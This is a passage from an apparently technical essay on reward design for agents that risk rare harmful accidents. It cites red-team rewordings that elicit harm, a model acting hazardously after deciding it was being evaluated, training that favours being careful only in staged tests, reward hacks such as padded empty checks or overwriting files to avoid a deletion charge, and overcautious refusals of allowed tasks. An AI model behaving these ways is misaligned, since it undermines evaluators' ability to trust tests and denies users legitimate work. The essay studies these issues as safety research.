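| Agent | Harm in the original tasks | Rewordings that led to harm, operating-system tasks | Rewordings that led to harm, tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0 in 5 runs | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 0 in 5 runs | 81.6% | 67.8% |

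This comparison exaggerates the effect of the wording. A task that causes harm in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of causing none in five runs. Each rewording also had up to ten rounds, and a task that causes harm in 12% of runs would do so at least once in ten runs about 72% of the time, even with its wording unchanged. The judge also made errors. Human reviewers fully confirmed only 79.5% of the results they examined that it had labeled harmful.

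A second test is a better guide to the harm rate. Jones and colleagues gave 117 human-verified requests to seven other agents without further rewording. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests led to harm in at least one of three runs. This implies that the average harm rate per run was at least 13% for the most resistant agent and at least 23% for the least resistant. These rates are close to or above the 16% threshold for group standardisation in the worked example. Even at 13%, a group with eight careless episodes would contain at least one accident about two-thirds of the time.

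In one recurring pattern, vague requests to clean up led agents to delete too much. A search like this could therefore find situations similar to the deletion example.

Scenarios written without feedback from the agent's own attempts can be much less effective against strong models. For *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) generated sets of matched tasks with the same tools and workflow, varying how risky the request looked and whether the agent had permission. When a routine-looking task called for a forbidden action, GPT-5.5 behaved unsafely in 0.5% of episodes and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 17.8%. But GPT-5.5 completed only 28.7% of the tasks that looked risky but were allowed. Further training on dangerous scenarios alone could make an agent like this even less useful.

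### Does training on generated scenarios reduce harm?

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, trained three models with GRPO on 2,353 generated scenarios. In 2,000 of them the request was harmful, another 235 were ambiguous and 118 were harmless. The reward combined the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final response and helpfulness, mostly through automatic checks. On four safety tests from other researchers, where a lower score is better, the models scored as follows:

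| Model | Average risk score | Agent-SafetyBench | Malicious instructions in the prompt | Tool-use ability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 → 15.9 | 61.1 → 16.3 | 91.3 → 47.3 | 83.7 → 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 → 24.8 | 59.3 → 21.0 | 99.0 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 → 28.2 | 54.7 → 40.4 | 69.5 → 69.8 | 68.4 → 71.0 |

Training on generated scenarios lowered harm on tests that the researchers had not written for the purpose. The improvement was uneven, and GLM-4.7-Flash became no better at resisting malicious instructions. A simpler reward based on refusals and permitted tools lowered Qwen3-8B's average to 24.2, so most of that model's improvement did not depend on the detailed scoring.

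This is weak evidence that the training would prevent kinds of accident it didn't include. Loye and colleagues took their training tools from existing benchmarks and datasets, so some of the test material may have resembled the training material. Most of the training also covered harmful requests, whereas the file-deleting agent receives an innocent one. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on accidents found by search and then tested it on kinds of accident deliberately left out of the training.

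The reward subtracts 0.6 when the reasoning in the final response is empty, because a model might otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut to a safe score. The researchers thought reasoning needed this protection even though the reward has no per-token penalty. However, a model can avoid the deduction by writing any text there, even a sentence that checks nothing.

### Agents that recognise a staged scenario

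An agent might notice that a scenario is artificial and be careful only there. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists features that earlier research linked to tests, including evaluation vocabulary, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal exchanges. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found signs of suspicion in the model's reasoning in 19% of episodes where it responded once and 6% of those where it kept acting on new observations. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes with such signs were unsafe, compared with 39% of those without.

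Suspicion of being tested may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that "the eval probably wants the pour done", then carried out the hazardous action. Asking models directly whether they are in a test doesn't settle the question either. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), most said they were, but some treated being asked as a clue.

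Test recognition distorts measurements only slightly if it is uncommon. At the rates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that suspected a test in a fifth of episodes would have a measured unsafe rate of 36% instead of 39%. Any suspicion that the model didn't state would add to the error.

Recognition matters more in training, because a token cost rewards an agent for telling staged tasks from ordinary ones. Suppose half of the training tasks are staged, and skipping the check causes harm in 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the 500-token check from the worked example is worthwhile at harm rates above 2.5%. An agent that can't tell the tasks apart faces an average rate of about 10%, so it does best to check everywhere. One that can tell them apart earns more by checking only the staged tasks, so training favours that habit even if the agent has no intention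 to deceive.

Developers can respond by making the clue useless. AutoElicit makes small changes to ordinary requests and runs them on a working computer, and OpenAI's deployment simulation continues real conversations. The matched tasks in *AgentBoundary* suggest another method, which is to give harmless tasks the same odd wording and tools as dangerous ones so that the agent has to examine the actual situation. This works only for clues the developer has noticed. An agent may learn to rely on others, such as a home folder with too few files to belong to a real person.

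### Failures outside the search

The second objection is that a search finds only failures that its simulator can produce and its grader can detect. In the driving task, 12 numbers define the track, so the search cannot reveal how the agent handles a pedestrian. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) has a similar limit by design. It divides agent risks into 16 categories, provides seven examples for each family of scenarios and uses a language model to expand them. After filtering, each category has 67 scenarios, for a total of 1,072. The expansion adds variety but is meant to stay within the categories.

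Graders can exclude failures too. Jones and colleagues count only harm that the agent pursued deliberately after misreading what the user wanted, and exclude slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". Under that definition, it might not count as a failure if an agent deleted a user's home folder because of a mistaken HOME setting, even though the user would lose everything in it.

Random testing in the same simulator shares these blind spots and also misses most of the rare failures that the simulator can produce, so a search is still an improvement. A grader that compares every valuable file before and after an episode can catch losses that nobody predicted, whether or not the agent meant to cause them. When a new kind of accident happens in use, the developer can add it to the simulator and search for variations, but only after the first user has lost files.

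## Changing the reward: worst-case training, limits and charges for risk

Oversampling and searching both put an agent in dangerous situations more often during training. A developer can also leave the episodes as they are and change how much the harm in them counts.

### The Guarded Maze

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a simulated maze. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The short route crosses a zone where a guard stands in 20% of episodes and imposes a penalty. Penalties average 32 points, but most are smaller and a few are far larger. The long route avoids the guard.

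Crossing the zone loses the agent 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average, less than it would lose to the extra steps on the long route. An agent that maximises its average return therefore takes the short route. The long route is better when measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 5%. On the short route, the worst 5% are roughly the quarter of guard encounters with the largest losses, which average about 76 points.

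### Why the worst episodes are not enough

The standard way to maximise CVaR is to train only on the worst episodes. In the maze, Greenberg and colleagues ran 400 episodes before each update, and the standard method kept the 20 with the lowest returns. Each of these affected the update in proportion to:

its return − the highest return among the 20

This number is never positive, so the algorithm can discourage what the agent did but can't reinforce a success.

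At first, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and 10% by the long one. As training discouraged encounters with the guard, the long route's share rose to as much as 50%, but none of the long-route episodes was among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst 20 were usually episodes in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the target. Each had a return of −32, so all the differences were zero and learning stopped.

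Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that larger batches don't fix it. If a quarter of all episodes share the lowest return, training on the worst 5% of episodes in each batch of 400 has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of escaping this blindness within a million updates.

Their own method, CeSoR, starts by training on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones. In the maze, which took 250 updates, the rule was:

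share of episodes used = 1 − 0.95 × (updates so far ÷ 200), but never below 0.05

After 100 updates, for example, the algorithm trained on the worst 52.5% of episodes. Early updates therefore included successes on the long route. CeSoR also oversamples dangerous conditions, here by making the guard appear more often and impose larger penalties, and corrects for this with importance weights. A fifth of the episodes keep their natural conditions.

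The agent needed both changes to learn the long route. Training with oversampling alone still ignored successful episodes. When only the gradual narrowing was used, the agent settled on the short route, because early training used nearly all episodes and so favoured the route with the best average result.

Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR on two tasks with rarer dangers, using the worst 1% of episodes. In a driving task, the car in front braked hard in about 4% of episodes, and CeSoR's costs in the worst 1% were 28% lower than the other methods'. In the other task, an agent rented servers to handle user requests, and demand suddenly peaked about once in 72 episodes. CeSoR's costs in the worst 1% were 44% lower than with ordinary training and 17% lower than with the standard worst-case method, but its average cost was 7% higher than with ordinary training. The standard worst-case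 method always kept eight servers running, while CeSoR normally kept five and added more when demand rose.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap. The paper proves that the best behaviour under this rule also maximises CVaR if the cap equals the best possible agent's worst-5% cut-off. That cut-off isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches.

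Mead and colleagues tested capping in a harder maze with no limit on the charge for steps, running each method six times. All six agents trained with capping learned the long route. None of the agents given standard worst-case training reached the target, and a stronger version of that training learned the long route in two of its six runs. The comparison didn't include CeSoR. Capping was also sensitive to the lowest cap allowed. At the theoretically correct minimum, agents tended to settle on the short route before discovering the long one, and a lower minimum worked better.

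### The worst 5% when nothing has gone wrong

For the agent that deletes files, CVaR makes rare harm count for more. If the agent never checks, accidents occur in 0.1% of all episodes but make up 2% of the worst 5%. The break-even harm penalty therefore falls from 50 to 0.05 ÷ 0.02 = 2.5. If the developer uses the worst 1%, the penalty falls to 0.5, which fits even when rewards are limited to between −1 and 1.

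But this calculation assumes enough episodes for accidents to appear at their true rate. A batch of 400 episodes with 200 unchecked deletions has an 82% chance of containing no accident. The lowest returns then come from the careful episodes, which earn 0.95 instead of 1. If all the checks have the same length, the worst 20 returns are equal and the update is zero. Otherwise, the algorithm discourages the longest checks.

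The problem gets worse when checks are rare. Suppose only eight of the 400 episodes include a check and none includes an accident. All eight are among the worst 20, each 0.05 below the cut-off of 1. The other 12 have no effect, so the whole update discourages checking. An accident in another batch would outweigh many such updates. But if the run contains no accidents, checks are the worst events in the data, and training on the worst episodes teaches the agent to stop checking.

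CeSoR could help if the developer gave it control over how often a folder contains the only copy of someone's photographs. But it identifies dangerous conditions from low returns, so it also needs some accidents to start with. In its experiments, CeSoR limited importance weights to between 0.2 and 5. With photographs in half of the training folders, as in the earlier example, that limit would raise the correct weight of 0.002 to 0.2, and the harm would count 100 times as much as it should.

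Capping works unusually well in this example. With a cap of 0.95, a successful deletion earns the same reward with or without a check, so groups without accidents no longer reward skipping the check. Groups with an accident still reward checking. This is true even with group standardisation, provided that the algorithm caps rewards first. But once fewer than about 5% of episodes include a check, the estimated cut-off rises to 1. If the cap rises with it, skipping is rewarded again.

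### A limit on harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer sets a maximum harm rate instead of a harm penalty. The algorithm then adjusts the penalty, called a multiplier, during training:

reward = task score − token cost − multiplier × harm

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (harm rate in the batch − limit)

Harm is 1 if the episode ends in serious damage and 0 otherwise, and the multiplier can't fall below zero. The rule has the same form as the one in *LACONIC*, with harm in place of length.

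Suppose the limit is one accident in 10,000 episodes and each batch has 256 episodes, half of which include a check. With a step size of 4,000, the multiplier falls by 0.4 after a batch without an accident and rises by about 15 after a batch with one. If it starts at zero, it takes about 31 batches, or 8,000 episodes, to reach the break-even value of 50. Until then, token costs outweigh harm in the reward. A larger step size would shorten this period, but a single accident would then change the penalty drastically.

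If the agent then checks every time, accidents stop and the multiplier starts to fall. Once it drops below 50, skipping the check earns more again. In the long run, the best balance is to skip it in a tenth of episodes, which gives one accident in 10,000 episodes. This is what the developer asked for, but it might surprise a developer who wanted no accidents.

Uesato and colleagues object that constrained methods assume the agent incurs costs often during training. These methods aim to keep average costs below a threshold, whereas someone worried about catastrophes wants to avoid them entirely. The objection applies strongly to this example, where 88% of batches contain no accident. The multiplier would fall to zero over a long series of batches without an accident. The first accident would then carry no penalty and would raise the multiplier only for later episodes. A developer can prevent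 this by setting a minimum for the multiplier, but that minimum is then an ordinary harm penalty.

Token limits don't have this problem, because every episode has a length that can be measured. Even so, the convergence proof by Liu and colleagues for *LACONIC* assumes that the algorithm knows the exact averages. A batch of 256 episodes is enough to estimate average length reasonably well, but far too small to estimate a harm rate near 1 in 10,000. To have 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 episodes in a row without an accident.

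The multiplier has an advantage over a single update because it carries information from earlier accidents into later batches. Uesato and colleagues also suggest extending constrained methods with their techniques for finding rare failures, which could give better estimates of the harm rate. Neither idea solves the problem with group standardisation, under which no multiplier is large enough to make the update favour checking here.

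### Charging for expected harm

The developer can instead charge the agent each time it takes the risk. Replacing the rare penalty of 100 with its expected value, a charge of 0.1 on every unchecked deletion, gives careless episodes a reward of 0.90 and careful ones a reward of 0.95.

With plain rewards, the average update is the same as before, but the noise is gone. Checking is better by 0.05 in every comparison, so learning doesn't depend on a few enormous penalties. Uesato and colleagues point out that the number of episodes needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the square of the largest possible loss, so replacing a penalty of 100 with a charge of 0.1 greatly reduces that number.

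With group standardisation, the charge reverses the update. In a group with eight careful and eight careless episodes, each careful episode now has an advantage of +1 and each careless one −1. The careful episodes' advantages total +8, whereas before the charge they totalled −8 in groups without an accident. This happens in every group, whether or not an accident occurs.

#### When the estimate is wrong

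The method depends on the estimate of harm. If the developer underestimates the harm rate by a factor of three, at 1 in 3,000, the charge is only 0.033. Careless episodes then earn 0.967, more than the 0.95 for careful ones, and the standardised total goes back to −8, which removes all the benefit.

Overestimating the risk makes the agent waste tokens on checks. A check uses tokens worth 0.05 in reward, and if the true accident rate is 1 in 10,000, it prevents an average loss of only 0.01. A charge of 0.1 for skipping the check would still train the agent to check every time, so it would lose 0.04 per episode by the developer's own values. Charging for estimated harm gives a steadier training signal than penalizing actual accidents, but the accident penalty is right on average, whereas more training won't correct a charge that is too high or too low.

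Using the same charge for every folder also ignores differences in risk. Suppose half of the folders contain only temporary files, so deleting them can't cause an accident, while 1 in 500 deletions of the other folders does. The average is still 1 in 1,000, and a charge of 0.1 trains the agent to check every folder. Charges of 0 and 0.2 would train it to check only the risky half, if it can tell the two kinds apart by name. This would halve the tokens spent on checks without causing more accidents.

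The agent may also find harmful actions that the estimate misses. For instance, if the charge applies only to commands that delete files, the agent can avoid it by overwriting files with empty ones.

### Automatic judges of risk

To charge an agent for each risky step, a developer needs a program that estimates the risk of each command before it runs. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines this task for language-model agents. The program receives the user's request, the history so far, the proposed command and, if available, a description of the tool, and decides whether the command is unsafe.

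*StepGuard* (2026) found that existing judges erred in both directions, with some blocking too much and others too little. After initial training on labelled examples, its own model was much less accurate on safe cases than on unsafe ones. During later reinforcement learning, the researchers gave more weight to whichever kind of case the model was judging less accurately.

When a judge labels an action unsafe, the charge should also reflect the expected loss rather than the full harm penalty. Suppose a judge flags 90% of dangerous deletions and 10% of safe ones. If one deletion in 1,000 is dangerous, fewer than 1% of the flagged deletions are dangerous. At a harm penalty of 100, the right charge is about 0.89 for a flagged deletion and 0.01 for any other. Charging the full 100 for every flag would greatly exaggerate the danger. With the right charges, only flagged deletions justify the 0.05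 token cost of a check. If the agent can learn to recognise the cases that the judge flags, it will check about a tenth of deletions and prevent 90% of the accidents.

Loye and colleagues tested a reward based on a separate safety model, which gave each response +1 or −1. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score fell from 52.7 to 26.0, and the score for using tools correctly fell from 83.7 to 79.2. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the same reward reduced the tool-use score from 68.4 to 0.0. The agent mostly repeated text or failed to call tools, and it did the same in two further runs. Its risk score still improved from 37.1 to 20.7, because it could do little harm without being able to use tools.

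The more detailed reward that Loye and colleagues designed avoided this collapse. It automatically checks, for example, whether the agent called a required tool or followed a required order. A developer could add a criterion that the agent must list a folder before deleting it. But the reward adds up all the criteria over the episode, so it doesn't show the algorithm which step earned or lost points.

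*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes more precise penalties. Training applies a group-relative length penalty to successful episodes and separate penalties to the parts of an episode that contain formatting or tool-call errors. The error penalties directly change the advantages of the faulty tokens. In a successful episode, the algorithm reinforces those tokens less and shifts the difference to tokens without detected errors.

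These penalties don't cover harm, but a developer could treat an unchecked deletion as an error. The deletion command would then receive less credit than the rest of a successful episode. The length penalty would still favour the shorter episode, so the error penalty would have to be large enough to preserve the check.

### Free checks and paid checks

A developer can also remove the token cost of the 500-token check. Successful episodes then earn 1 with or without a check, so only accidents create a difference in reward. With plain rewards and a harm penalty of 100, this raises the benefit of checking from 0.05 to 0.1 per episode. Distinguishing that benefit from chance then takes about 4,000 careless episodes instead of 16,000.

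Another option is to reward the agent for checking. A bonus of 0.1 for checking has the same effect on the comparison between checking and skipping as a charge of 0.1 for skipping. The table gives the total advantage of eight checking episodes in a group of 16, averaged over all groups. A positive number favours checking.

| Reward | Plain rewards | With group standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Harm penalty of 100 | +0.2 | −7.9 |
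| Harm penalty of 100, with a cap of 0.95 | +0.4 | +0.02 |
| Harm penalty of 100, with free checks | +0.4 | +0.02 |
| Charge of 0.1 for an unchecked deletion, no harm penalty | +0.2 | +8 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for a check, no harm penalty | +0.2 | +8 |

The cap and the free check give a signal with the correct sign under standardisation, but it is weak because it comes only from the 0.8% of groups with an accident. If no accident occurs in training, they can't teach the agent to check. The charge and the bonus still can, because they depend on the developer's estimate of harm rather than on accidents.

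#### Checks that check nothing

Exempting checks from the token cost, or rewarding them, gives the agent an incentive to produce text that merely looks like a check. If check tokens are exempt, the agent can avoid the token cost by moving its ordinary reasoning into the check. If each check earns a reward of 0.1 and has a token cost of 0.05, the agent can make 20 unnecessary checks and gain as much as it would by completing the task. Rewarding at most one check per deletion prevents this, but the agent can still list the folder, ignore what it finds and delete everything. The listing command might take 20 tokens, which adds a token cost of only 0.002.

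*SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) uses several safeguards against such padding in a model that reasons about the safety of images and text. Its reward penalises reasoning with fewer than three steps, but each additional step adds less than the one before. The reward also depends on how many steps are repeats. Another term scores whether the steps are relevant, accurate and logical, but only when the final answer is good enough. Requiring a good final answer would offer little protection in the deletion example, where nearly every careless episode also ends well.

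A better test is whether the check changes what the agent does. The developer could put photographs in some of the folders, which is again a form of oversampling, and reward the agent for leaving them alone. An agent that listed the folder and then deleted the photographs would get no reward for listing it.

In MOSAIC, Agarwal and colleagues' length penalty starts at 400 tokens per turn, so it already doesn't apply to short checks. They also gave GPT-4o the option of an explicit check, without training the model. Its harm score on malicious tasks fell from 0.31 to 0.07, but its refusals of harmless tasks rose from 0 to 19%. For GPT-5, the harm score fell from 0.11 to 0.06 and these refusals rose from 0 to 24%.

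Training moved Phi-4 in the opposite direction. It refused 19% of harmless tasks, down from 43%, but it followed more malicious instructions, both in the user's prompt (28%, up from 19%) and in tool results (39%, up from 28%). Phi-4 started out overcautious, and the reward combined safety with appropriateness, so some loss of caution may have been a reasonable tradeoff. These results show why developers should measure needless refusals and missed dangers separately.

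#### Allowances that depend on risk

A free allowance for every episode is simpler than an exemption for checks, but it must be large enough for the tasks that need the most thought. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) tested allowances on decisions that require long calculations. Before reinforcement learning, its 4-billion-parameter model used about 2,100 tokens per decision and was 60.4% accurate. After training with a 512-token allowance, it used about half as many tokens, and its accuracy fell to 52.9%.

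An allowance of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 points on problems where the model had used fewer than 512 tokens. But accuracy fell by 5.9 points on the problems that needed the most reasoning, where the model had used between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens. Increasing the allowance to 3,072 tokens reduced this loss to 4.2 points.

The allowance could instead depend on the risk of the next action. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) similarly lets the user choose an acceptable risk of a wrong answer, then sets the point at which the model may stop reasoning. A developer could set a much lower acceptable risk for a deletion than for a search. But setting a stopping point for an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 would take many examples with known outcomes, including some accidents. The method also controls reasoning during use and doesn't change the model's training.

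No published method appears to train an agent with a token allowance that grows with the damage its next command could do. MOSAIC comes closest, but it gives dangerous and harmless turns the same allowance.

### What reward shaping can guarantee

Adding a bonus for checking is a kind of reward shaping, and shaping can change which behaviour is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell describe a form that doesn't. The developer gives every situation a number, called its potential, and adds to each step:

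extra reward = discount × potential of the new situation − potential of the old one

Suppose the discount factor is 1. The developer gives a potential of 0.1 to situations where the agent has listed the folder and 0 to all others, including the end of the episode. The agent earns 0.1 when it first lists the folder and loses 0.1 when the episode ends. Listing the folder again earns nothing, because the potential is already 0.1. The extra rewards add up to zero, however many checks the agent makes.

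This guarantees that the shaping can't make a bad behaviour optimal, and it prevents the agent from collecting endless bonuses. For the same reason, shaping can't make checking worthwhile if the original reward favours skipping the check. If the harm penalty is missing or too small, the developer has to change what the reward favours by adding an ordinary bonus or charge.

The guarantee also doesn't mean training will find the best behaviour. Shaping can speed up algorithms that learn after each step, because the agent gets a signal before the final outcome. GRPO with a single score per episode adds up the rewards before computing advantages, so in this example the shaping rewards cancel and the advantages don't change.

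The developer could use potentials to signal expected harm without replacing the actual harm penalty. An unchecked deletion would lower the potential by 0.1, so the agent would lose 0.1 immediately and get it back at the end of the episode, when the outcome was known. If the deletion had destroyed the photographs, the agent would also lose 100. An error in the estimated risk would leave the best behaviour unchanged, but the final penalty would be as rare and noisy as before. The permanent charge of 0.1 removes that noise because the agent never gets it back, but for the same reason the estimate has to be right.
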